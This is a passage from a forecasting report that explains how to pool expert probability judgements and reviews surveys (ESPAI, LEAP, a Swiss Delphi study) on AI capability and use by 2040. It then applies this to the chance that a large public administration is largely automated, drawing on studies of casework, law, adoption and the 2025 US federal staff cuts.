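All the rules so far treat the experts equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights them by their performance on seed questions. Seed questions concern quantities in the experts' own field whose true values the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high. These values divide the range into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

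The expert's calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. With ten seed questions, an expert whose four intervals contain one, four, four and one of the true values scores about 0.83 under a standard chi-square approximation. If the intervals contain three, three, two and two, half the true values lie outside the expert's 90% ranges, and the score falls to about 0.014.

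A second score, I, measures how informative her answers are, so that nobody can get a high weight by giving very wide ranges. Her weight is w = C × I, or zero if C is below a chosen cut-off. The pooled probability is the weighted mean, (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ). If the two experts in the example are equally informative, the first gets about 60 times the weight of the second.

Suppose the five panelists, in order of their answers, earn weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The pooled probability is then 17.5%, and the 90% answer has no effect. With weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, it would be 61%. The same five answers can therefore produce very different pooled probabilities, depending on which panelists did well on the seed questions.

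Performance weights assume that skill on the seed questions carries over to the real one. That is plausible when the questions are alike, as when engineers estimate the failure rates of similar valves. The seed questions for the administration milestone should therefore be short-term questions about agencies rather than benchmarks, but ten of them would still give unstable weights. Until a panel has a longer record on such questions, equal weights are safer, and the organiser can publish the performance-weighted result alongside the equal-weighted one.

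### Pooling whole curves

Surveys that ask for several years or probabilities have to pool curves instead of single numbers. In the ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues took the arithmetic mean of the respondents' gamma curves at every year. Their date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task is the year in which this average curve reaches 50%. ESPAI's probability for any year is therefore a mean, so it is sensitive to the most extreme answers and tends to stay near 50%.

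Müller and Bostrom instead published the median of the respondents' even-odds years. The two methods can give quite different dates for the same beliefs. Here are possible curves for the five experts:

| By the end of | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Second expert | 10% | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| Third expert | 30% | 50% | 60% | 66% |
| Fourth expert | 60% | 65% | 68% | 70% |
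| Fifth expert | 90% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Mean | 39% | 45% | 49% | 52% |

The fourth and fifth experts reach 50% before 2040, the third in 2050, and the first two after 2070. The median of these years is 2050, but the average curve doesn't reach 50% until about 2063 because the first two experts' low probabilities bring the average down. The median year depends only on when each expert's curve crosses 50%, while the average curve depends on how high every curve is in each year. Taking the median of the five probabilities in each year, instead of the mean, would also give 2050. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and ESPAI's 2047 come from different pooling rules, so comparing them partly compares the rules.

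LEAP often asks about quantities, such as the share of revenue from newly approved drugs that will come from drugs discovered with AI. Each respondent gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to these three values, using a beta distribution if the quantity has limits at both ends, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution if it has only one limit. They then mix the distributions in proportion to respondents' survey weights. The result is what we would get by repeatedly picking a respondent at random, using those weights, and drawing an outcome from that person's distribution.

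For AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the median of the individual median forecasts was 25% and the median of the pooled distribution was 22.8%, so the choice of rule made little difference to the central figure. But the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 8.4% to 53.8%, a range that the 25% figure alone doesn't show. The extremes of the pooled distribution are less reliable because they depend on the type of curve used, as no expert gave figures below their 25th percentile or above their 75th. Murphy and colleagues warn that the pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, since mixing well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one.

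### Disagreement and individual doubt

A pooled distribution can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. The law of total variance separates these two sources. The total variance is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their mean forecasts. Suppose one expert expects software to settle 20% of an agency's cases and another expects 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of their own variances is 100. Each mean lies 10 points from the midpoint of 30%, so the variance of the means is also 100, and disagreement accounts for half of the total variance of 200.

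Across all LEAP questions that let experts express their uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and individual uncertainty for 49%. Someone who consults a single expert and treats her range as the full uncertainty will therefore miss about half the variance, on average. Among the public, disagreement accounted for a larger share, 63%.

Individual experts' uncertainty and the disagreement between experts both grow with the time to the outcome. For the share of American working hours assisted by generative AI, the standard deviation of the pooled distribution was 5.7 points for 2025 and 22 points for 2030. Individual uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. These figures imply that the typical expert's own standard deviation rose from about 4.6 to 16 points, while the standard deviation between experts rose from about 3.4 to 15.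 Surveying more experts would give a more precise estimate of their average view, but it wouldn't reduce their disagreement. Grace and colleagues caution that the confidence interval around ESPAI's 2023 curve was narrower because the sample was larger, not because respondents' views had converged.

A single figure is most misleading when the answers form two clusters. Suppose five experts think the law will block automation and answer 5%, while five others think it won't and answer 70%. The mean and the median are both 37.5%, which none of the ten believes. An eleventh expert would move the median to 5% by joining the first group or to 70% by joining the second. The mean would move only to about 35% or 40%, still far from any expert's answer.

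A ministry that sees only "37.5%" might prepare for a future halfway between the ones the two clusters expect. If it sees both clusters and their reasons, it can watch for the court ruling or statute that would show which group is right. Readers may not be able to spot such clusters from quartiles alone. On LEAP's question about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems, a quarter of experts gave 30% or less for 2040 and a quarter gave 81% or more. Those quartiles would fit either two separate camps or an even spread of opinion, so readers need a chart of the individual answers to tell which it is.

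### What to publish

The organiser should choose and state the pooling rule, along with any floor, weights or extremising factor, before she sees any answers. Otherwise, someone could pick whichever defensible formula gives the figure they want. For the five experts, they could report 27% by extremising or 39% by taking the mean.

For a small panel, the median is a sensible headline figure. The arithmetic mean is a useful second result, because comparing the two shows whether there are a few very high or low answers that the median gives little weight. When the two are far apart, readers should look at the individual answers before using either. With a panel of ten, all the answers can be published anonymously. Reports on large surveys should include the quartiles and a chart, and make clear whether an interval describes the spread of opinion or only the uncertainty about its average.

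The number of answers also belongs next to the result, and it should be the number for that question, not for the whole survey. In a panel of five, one person's withdrawal can lower the mean from 39% to 26%. A complete statement for the example could read:

The five experts answered 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, which gives a median of 30% and an arithmetic mean of 39%. We chose the median as our main result before collecting the answers, gave everyone equal weight and did not extremise.

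## What published surveys say about AI by 2040

The surveys compared here include expert forecasts of how capable AI will be by 2040 and how widely people will use it. Someone estimating the chance that a benefits agency will run mostly on software has to judge both. But none of the survey questions is about the probability of either milestone in this report, and none of the answers can substitute for that probability.

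Most of the nearest questions come from LEAP, a standing expert panel. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers AI in science and medicine, and the Forecasting Research Institute has summarised a later wave on AI's importance and AGI. Portfolio reports the results of the latest ESPAI survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. *Brace for Impact* (Gerlich, 2024) describes the Swiss Delphi study in the last row.

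| Question | Answers collected | Group | Central answer | Spread | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI's importance in 2040 will be at level 8, 9 or 10 of the Technological Richter Scale | April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Means of 35%, 24% and 11% | Not given in the summary | Deployment |
| Year in which most LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | Feasibility |
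| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2042 | Not given in the summary | Feasibility |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can fully automate all occupations | December 2024 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2098 | Not given in the summary | Feasibility |
| Probability that, by 2040, AI will have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics or given substantial help with a solution | August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | 60% | Middle half of experts: 30% to 81% | Feasibility |
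| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040 that will come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them | August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | 25% | Middle half of the pooled distribution: 8.4% to 53.8% | Deployment |
| Share of US electricity "used for training and deploying AI systems" in 2040 | August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | 12% | A quarter of experts above 20%, a tenth above 30% | Deployment |
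| Probability that AI will cause unemployment of 40–50% by 2040 | Presumably between March 2023 and June 2024 | 30 specialists (Swiss Delphi) | 90% | None published | Deployment |

The spread of dates for AGI shows how unsure the typical expert is, while the range for the Millennium Prize question shows how much experts disagree.

### AGI and machines that do every task

LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. Software that costs €250,000 a year to run could therefore count as AGI, even though an agency would have no financial reason to replace a caseworker paid €50,000 a year with it.

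A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary defines the milestone differently, as AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a field is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so anyone who had the footnote's definition in mind would probably give a later date.

ESPAI's question about tasks sets a higher technical standard than LEAP's, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Even so, the AI researchers in ESPAI gave even odds by 2042, eight years before LEAP's date. They also answered more than a year earlier, when AI could do less, which is another reason to expect a later date.

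Other differences between the surveys may explain some of this. ESPAI asks when machines could do the work, while LEAP requires a product to be on sale and most panelists to agree that it qualifies, and that agreement could take years. ESPAI also tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. LEAP's panel, unlike ESPAI's, includes economists and policy researchers, although its earlier waves found only small differences between fields. ESPAI's date comes from an average curve and LEAP's from a median. The published results don't show how much each of these differences matters.

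The year by which ESPAI respondents give machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task has moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Portfolio notes that the expected wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18. Some of the latest shift may be due to who replied. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers think staff of the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences ESPAI recruits from.

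ESPAI's two dates are 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The gap between them is nearly as wide as in the 2023 round, and the researchers still can't fully explain it, so anyone who quotes ESPAI on feasibility should give both dates.

News reports can make experts sound much more confident than the surveys do. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (November 2026) reported that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Superintelligent AI usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, so it should be harder to build than LEAP's AGI. But "may" doesn't give a probability, and an expert could honestly use it whether they put the chance for 2027 at 3% or 60%.

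### What could hold AI back

In spring 2026, LEAP also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's summary includes no figures for this question, but panelists mentioned several obstacles in 2025 when explaining other forecasts.

Some panelists doubted that current language models could produce new mathematical ideas and thought this would require a different design. Others pointed out that data centres need chips, building permits, cooling water and power lines. Several thought AI companies were losing too much money on their main business to keep building at the same pace. On medicine, panelists mentioned slow drug approval and companies that are reluctant to change how they work.

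These obstacles would affect the milestones differently. A shortage of power lines could delay AGI and make agents expensive to run. Reluctance to change could keep caseworkers in their jobs even if AGI arrived in 2032.

### AI's importance by 2040

The Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8, and agriculture is at level 9. Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

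On average, experts gave a 70% probability to the top three levels combined, and superforecasters gave 65.5%. The public expected lower levels. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question in LEAP's summer 2025 survey. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

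The same people answered twice, so this is better evidence of changed minds than the shift between ESPAI's rounds. Among participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up more than one level and 11% moved down more than one level. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

The experts' 35% for levels 9 and 10 looks high compared with their 25% for AGI by 2039, especially since the 25% assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The gap may partly be because the first figure is a mean and the second a median. Experts may also believe that AI could become as important as agriculture without outperforming strong professionals in every office job.

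The scale measures deployment, since a technology nobody uses doesn't change society. But it is too broad to be much use to a ministry for staffing questions. Electricity reached almost every government office in the industrial world during the twentieth century, yet governments employed far more office staff at its end than at its start. A panelist could put AI at level 8 and still expect benefits agencies to keep most of their caseworkers.

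### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one of them in the 25 years before the LEAP survey. The median expert in the survey gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a tenth of the experts answered 95% or more and another tenth answered 10% or less.

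Different kinds of experts, superforecasters and the public all gave similar forecasts, so most of the disagreement was between individuals within each group. LEAP's analysis of their written reasons suggests why they disagreed.

The panelists disagreed partly about evidence. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, an AI company, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. One panelist with a low forecast instead cited the Clay institute's president, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

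Many people with low forecasts also relied on the slow historical pace. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year, or 0.6 expected solutions in the 15 years to 2040. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. A single past solution is a weak basis for a rate, but the calculation shows that the historical pace alone doesn't justify a very low forecast for 2040 if mathematicians use AI in most serious work by then.

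Panelists also interpreted the question differently. Those who gave high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while those who gave low ones followed the resolution criteria, which require a contribution that probably couldn't have come about without AI. Some pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. This is a strong reason to doubt an award by 2027 but a weak one for 2040, since a proof published as late as 2038 could still qualify.

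The panelists gave these answers a year before the apparent AI solution that Todd reports, so they are out of date. Anyone asked today would probably give a much higher estimate. Even a confirmed proof would mainly be evidence of feasibility, because a single laboratory can produce one without any other organisation changing how it works.

### Drugs, electricity and working hours

AI-discovered drugs must go through a series of slow steps before they can be sold, so experts expected them to supply only 1.6% of the relevant sales in 2027 and 5% in 2030. Panelists with low forecasts argued that a new drug typically needs more than ten years to get through the American approval process, and that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have entered the last phase of trials.

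The three groups largely agreed about those years but not about 2040. The median forecast for 2040 was 25% among experts, 45% among superforecasters and 15% among the public. A drug discovered in 2028 could be on sale by 2040, so the forecast depends on how quickly pharmaceutical companies adopt AI over the next few years. Some panelists expected competition to force rapid adoption, while others thought adoption would take at least a decade.

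Some of the spread in estimates may again come from the question's wording. One panelist assumed that earlier attempts to use machine learning would count as AI discovery, while another asked whether older statistical methods counted. A company could report very different shares of AI-discovered drugs for the same set of drugs, depending on which methods count.

The median expert expected AI's share of American electricity consumption to rise from 4% in 2027 to 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Superforecasters expected slightly less, 10% in 2040, so they aren't consistently more or less optimistic about AI than the experts. The share is a poor guide to how much work AI does, because if chips became twice as efficient, AI could do twice as much work with the same electricity. Panelists disagreed about whether such gains would reduce consumption or lead companies to run more AI.

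The share of working hours in which AI assists is a closer measure of what happens in an office. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. But that share can rise without any official losing her job or any agentic system choosing a tool.

### Forecasts with a condition or without a date

Some forecasts for 2040 apply only if something else happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises a LEAP wave from May and June 2026, in which the median expert expected about two of the ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, as now. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that the number will be four or more. For someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, that scenario adds 0.2 × 25%, or five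 percentage points, to the overall probability of four or more.

LEAP forecasts for other years also limit what a consistent forecaster can say about 2040. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. The figure for 2040 should therefore be at least 75%. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them.

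The same wave included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying these gives roughly 31% by 2035, so a matching estimate for 2040 would be between 31% and 62%. The public's median estimate was much lower, at 35% by 2050.

ESPAI's most quoted figure is the chance, with no deadline, that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median researcher put it at 10% in the 2024 round, up from 5% in 2023, and the 2024 mean was 18.3%. LEAP's median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Neither survey's figures are for 2040, and they measure different outcomes. LEAP counted only events in which more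 than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, while ESPAI also included loss of power.

### The Swiss Delphi study

The most dramatic forecast in the table is a 90% probability that AI will push unemployment to 40–50% by 2040. Gerlich, who works at a Swiss business school, obtained it from 30 senior specialists in AI or international affairs at organisations such as Microsoft, OpenAI, the University of Cambridge, the World Bank and the United Nations. Gerlich doesn't state in the article how many people he invited or how many of the 30 study labour markets.

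The panel worked in three rounds. In the first, the experts answered open-ended questions, which produced 1,947 "sub-factors". The research team condensed these into themes and scenarios, which the experts assessed in the second round. In the third, the experts reviewed the most important scenarios and could confirm or change their views, with the stated aim of reaching consensus. Gerlich then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of possible futures from assumed probability distributions and counts how often each outcome occurs.

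The unemployment forecast is too vague to judge in 2041. It doesn't include a country, a statistic, or how long unemployment must stay at that level. If 40–50% unemployment has a 90% probability, every other outcome has to share the remaining 10%, including today's level, the roughly 25% that the United States reached in the Great Depression, and 60%. The experts may have meant "at least 40%", but 90% would still be extraordinarily confident.

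The article gives one probability per outcome and no spread, so readers can't tell how many of the 30 experts were that confident. All 30 may have answered close to 90%, or the procedure may have removed the dissent, because a Delphi study that aims for consensus encourages people to give up unusual views.

Several other figures suggest that the panel didn't treat its probabilities as degrees of belief. The study gives a 100% probability that governments will fail to adapt their regulations to the speed of AI, which means that no evidence could change the forecast. It also gives a 100% probability that AI and quantum computing will increase security risks, but this is inconsistent with its explanation that the increase will come from security systems becoming more vulnerable, which it gives a probability of only 60%.

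Some of the study's statements can't turn out wrong. For example, it gives a 65% probability that pressure from unemployment "could lead to increased social unrest", which would remain true even if no unrest followed. For other statements, it is unclear whether the probability assumes mass unemployment. The study gives an 80% probability that unemployment will cause more depression and other mental illness. If that figure applies only to futures with mass unemployment, which has a 90% probability, the chance of both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If the figure is the overall probability, the chance of both is 80%.

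The simulation can't correct these weaknesses because its distributions rest largely on the experts' judgements. Thousands of draws reproduce those judgements with less random noise, so if the experts were too confident, the simulated results would be too.

The evidence Gerlich cites also supports a much weaker claim than his forecast. He mentions a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that nearly a third of activities in 60% of occupations could be automated. That estimate concerns feasibility. A consultant who no longer has to do a third of her tasks may take on more clients, and even if her employer cuts staff, the people who leave may find other work.

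ESPAI and LEAP don't strictly contradict the Swiss result, because AI could put many people out of work before it can do every job. But the median LEAP expert gives AGI no more than a 25% chance by 2039. To be consistent with that estimate, the Swiss panel would have to think a historic collapse in employment is almost certain even though AI will probably still fall short of good professionals in some office jobs. This is even harder to explain because the Swiss answers are older, and experts knew less in 2024 about how capable AI would soon become.

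Other experts share part of the panel's concern. Brandt and Segal surveyed 350 foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026, and almost all agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI. They disagreed about almost everything else in the survey about what to expect by 2035. A ministry could use the Swiss study's scenarios as a list of consequences to consider, but it shouldn't use the 90% figure in a staffing plan.

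## Estimating the chance that a large public administration is automated

The published surveys don't include a question on how likely it is that a large public administration will run mostly on software by 2040. A forecaster can estimate this by splitting the milestone into steps that must all happen, estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities. Four steps cover the draft definition.

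| Step | What must happen in time for the 2040 deadline |
|---|---|
| Capability | Software can settle at least three quarters of a large body's cases as reliably as officials do |
| Law | At least one body on the list may lawfully let software do this |
| Adoption | At least one of those bodies does it across its whole caseload |
| Staffing | At least one of those bodies then needs no more than a quarter of its 2026 staff, with no smaller caseload and no worse service |

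### What software could do with the casework

*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024), a study of British central government, provides a baseline for capability. It examined 377 online services, from urgent passports to criminal record checks, and estimated that they handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, many from roadside cameras and insurers. The study concentrated on the 201 services in which the government has to make a decision, which handle about 143 million transactions.

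For each of the 201 services, a member of the team read the web page, followed the application as a citizen would, and worked out what officials would have to do. The team described this work using 193 standard tasks from an international classification of occupations, such as checking information or filing documents. The average service needed about seven tasks. The team classified each task as routine or non-routine, and treated a service as highly automatable if at least 75% of its tasks were routine. Services that met this threshold handle 84% of the 143 million transactions.

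The 84% can include services in which software could not settle any case alone. A service with eight tasks, six of them routine, is above the line even if an official must do the other two in every case. Only 66 of the 201 services consisted entirely of routine tasks. The index also ignores how long each task takes. If the six routine tasks take two minutes each and the other two take 20 minutes each, automating the routine ones saves 12 of 52 minutes, or 23%.

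The researchers also did not test any software on real cases or measure how much of the work was already automatic. They worked from web pages without the agencies' help, and counted only the transactions that start a service. Their data include about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but not the work on almost 1.4 million existing claims. Benefits were also among the least automatable topics, so the 84% is a poor guide to the housing-benefit office.

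The study's estimate of savings is much smaller than one might expect from the 84%. Saving one minute on each highly automatable transaction, an assumption chosen to show the scale, would free about 2 million hours a year, or 1,200 person-years. Britain had about 500,000 civil servants, so this equals the work of 0.24% of them. About 278,500 worked in service delivery, and freeing three quarters of those staff would require software to save nearly three hours per transaction. Many of these staff do work that the study left out, which is another reason not to treat its percentage as a staffing forecast. Straub and colleagues say that AI can't directly replace these officials.

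The study probably understates what is feasible in one respect. Its method is based on the assumption that software handles routine tasks best, but language models can also draft replies and assess written explanations. The team rated the potential of 20 of the less routine services to benefit from such models, scoring 14 as medium and one as high. AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

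Studies that start from jobs instead of transactions give lower figures. Three French government inspectorates applied an International Labour Organization method to the whole public sector and estimated that about one public employee in seven is significantly exposed to AI, mostly in administrative and support work (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026, *Le déploiement de l’intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques*). Half of all public employees are barely exposed, because they teach classes, patrol streets or otherwise deal with people directly. A benefits agency has far more administrative work than a school, so the exposed share of its staff should be well above one in seven. But exposure means only that AI could affect a job's tasks, and the inspectors warn that it doesn't imply a gain in productivity.

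PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* describes a World Economic Forum framework that rates half of 70 government functions as ready for agentic systems now. The leading functions are managing appointments, validating documents and giving the public information. None of these requires software to decide whether somebody receives a benefit. The capability step still looks like the most probable of the four, because AI has 14 more years to improve and experts have a record of underestimating its progress.

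### Whether the law lets software decide

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing. A national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, allows a fully automated decision if another legal provision permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion. Software may therefore calculate a standard tax bill, but an official must decide whether a family's circumstances justify an exception.

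Letier and colleagues list transparency, explainability, audits and human supervision among the duties that European and French rules impose on public bodies. If supervision means that officials check a random sample of decisions each month, software can still settle most cases on its own. If an official has to look at every refusal before the agency sends it, an agency that refuses 30% of claims can settle at most 70% of them without an official, which is below the 75% that the draft definition requires.

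Appeals reduce the share further. Suppose software decides 80% of cases, and people appeal a tenth of those decisions to an official. Software then settles only 72% of cases without an official, and the agency falls short of the limit.

Whether legislators change these rules will depend partly on public opinion. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions, handled either by officials or with AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When people read that nobody could fully understand the system, reverse the dependence on it or challenge its decisions, both their trust and their sense of control fell sharply.

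The researchers call this pattern "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency may hide problems that later turn the public against the system. The experiment measured reactions to invented descriptions, so it doesn't show how people will feel after ten years of fast and mostly correct decisions. It suggests that a law permitting automated decisions could be vulnerable after a scandal. However, the milestone requires only one country with a qualifying body to have such a law and keep it for long enough.

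### Adoption across a whole agency

Governments are starting many AI projects, but the number of projects is weak evidence of how much casework software settles. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory issued in April 2026, more than double the previous year's total. An assistant that summarises meetings can count as one use, just like a system that handles a million claims. The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, has put agentic systems into three of its offices to process requests, but an executive at the systems' supplier promised that the systems wouldn't pay out money or make final decisions.

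Other countries are at a similar stage. According to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026), Irish officials use AI unevenly, mainly to draft, summarise and process documents. Letier and colleagues found that French ministries ran between 0 and 74 AI projects each, and together committed only €26.2 million to AI between 2023 and 2025. The inspectors warn of a "graveyard of proofs of concept", trials that worked but never spread. They also found that AI project costs are hard to estimate and often exceed the forecast.

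A trial can succeed without much change to the rest of the agency, while full adoption means replacing old databases, rewriting procedures and deciding who answers for a mistake. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reviews research on digital government and concludes that these organisational changes matter at least as much as the quality of the model. The paper is a synthesis and doesn't test the claim, but large computer projects are consistent with it. HeadTopics' *Federal government to spend $1 billion on AI and digital transformation* reports that the final phase alone of a Canadian programme to modernise benefits delivery has a budget of 705 million Canadian dollars over six years, which is more than two fifths of the time between 2026 and 2040.

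Some narrower projects have produced large gains quickly. Virginia used an agentic system to scan regulatory documents and cut permit processing time by nearly 80%, according to PYMNTS. In France, AI search tools helped officials reduce the average response time for users of one feedback service from 19 days to three. Such results make it easier for an agency to get funding for a bigger project, but they are still far from having software settle most of an agency's cases.

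### From automated cases to fewer staff

Automating three quarters of an agency's cases removes less than three quarters of its work, because software will take the easy cases first. Suppose the easiest three quarters of cases occupy 45% of staff time. After software takes them over, 55% of the work remains. To operate with a quarter of its staff, the agency would then have to handle the difficult cases in less than half the time they take now.

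To handle the same caseload with a quarter of the staff, an agency must quadruple its productivity, which over 14 years requires growth of about 10.4% a year. *Artificial Intelligence for Public Use* (Lodefalk, Engberg and colleagues, 2025) simulates the Swedish public sector over 20 years, and in its main scenario AI raises productivity growth from 0.2% to only 0.7% a year. Demand for public workers still rises by about 4% in that scenario, compared with 15% without further use of AI.

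That simulation covers nurses and teachers as well as clerks, so an agency full of office workers should see larger effects. The researchers also chose the size of AI's effect, assuming that AI would make the most exposed occupations 15% more productive by 2034. They describe their results as comparisons between scenarios, not forecasts. An agency would hardly shrink by three quarters under that assumption, and a forecaster who expects AI to do most office work by 2034 would reject it.

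Past staffing data offer only indirect evidence about AI. In *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026) studied American federal agencies from 2019 to 2024. Where an agency's staff shifted towards occupations with high exposure to AI, the share of routine jobs fell and the share of expert jobs rose. The researchers describe this as reallocation, not displacement. But they gave each occupation a fixed exposure score, so an agency's score could change only when its mix of staff changed. The study therefore can't show whether AI caused these changes.

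How managers use the time saved is a political choice. The Irish proposals would use it to improve services, and two other Irish departments, in a separate paper, expect AI to transform more jobs than it eliminates. Consultants disagree with some departments about where savings will come from. Bolton and Ainsley (2026), in *Government may need to rethink its search area*, argue that automating contact with citizens brings smaller improvements than British departments expect, and that back-office work is a more promising target.

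### The American staff cuts of 2025

The number of officials can also fall without automation, as it did in the United States in 2025. Staff at 22 major federal agencies fell by 11.3% in about a year, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Body | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
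|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 agencies | 2,268,585 | 2,012,614 | −11.3% |
| Department of the Treasury, which includes the IRS | 117,063 | 86,461 | −26.1% |
| Social Security Administration | 57,952 | 49,988 | −13.7% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 480,075 | 445,256 | −7.3% |
| Department of Education | 4,273 | 2,326 | −45.6% |

The agencies recorded 377,722 departures and 127,360 new hires. About 83% of the departures were retirements or resignations, including those of 128,589 people who had accepted a deferred resignation offer, which let them stay on paid leave until they left. Formal layoffs, which the government calls reductions in force, made up less than 2%. GAO attributes the decline in staff to presidential directives that encouraged people to leave, ordered agencies to prepare layoffs and restricted hiring.

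Other counts are similar. Pew Research Center puts the federal workforce at 2,312,301 in December 2024 and 2,074,649 a year later, a fall of 10.3%. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) quotes the head of the government's personnel office, who expected about 317,000 departures for the year. GAO's number is about 60,000 higher because it includes temporary staff and people who moved to another agency.

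*Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?* (Resh, Ming and colleagues, 2025) notes that some politicians justified such cuts by pointing to AI. But GAO classifies departures by how people left, not by whether software took over their work. Its figures also exclude contractors, so they can't show how many people now do the agencies' work. The clearest example of the problem is the US Agency for International Development, whose staff fell by 95%, from 4,895 to 258, because the government shut down most of its programmes. If the agency had been large enough, a question based only on staff numbers would have counted this as automation.

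Agencies later replaced some of the people who had left. Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, describes an analysis of these hires. The personnel office disputed the findings, saying agencies hadn't replaced about 85% of those who left under the programmes. Both figures are compatible with a large, lasting reduction in staff, but neither shows whether the remaining staff kept up with the work.

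Whether telephone service at the Social Security Administration has improved depends on how waits are measured. The agency's head told Congress that the wait on the national line had fallen from 42 minutes to under five. *Social security chief touts customer service metrics* contrasts this with the inspector general's finding that people who accepted a callback waited more than 100 minutes on average in the 2025 financial year. The agency also moved 1,000 staff from local offices to the phones from July 2025, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, a critical account from the think tank CBPP. Faster answers on the phone could therefore have meant worse service for people who visited an office.

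The cuts show that a determined government can shrink its workforce much faster than normal. Five consecutive years of cuts at the 2025 rate would leave the Treasury with about 22% of its original staff. But the cuts may also make automation harder. According to ExecutiveGov, the GAO warned that earlier cuts at the IRS had left fewer employees with the skills to develop and support AI tools.

### The cases for a high and a low probability

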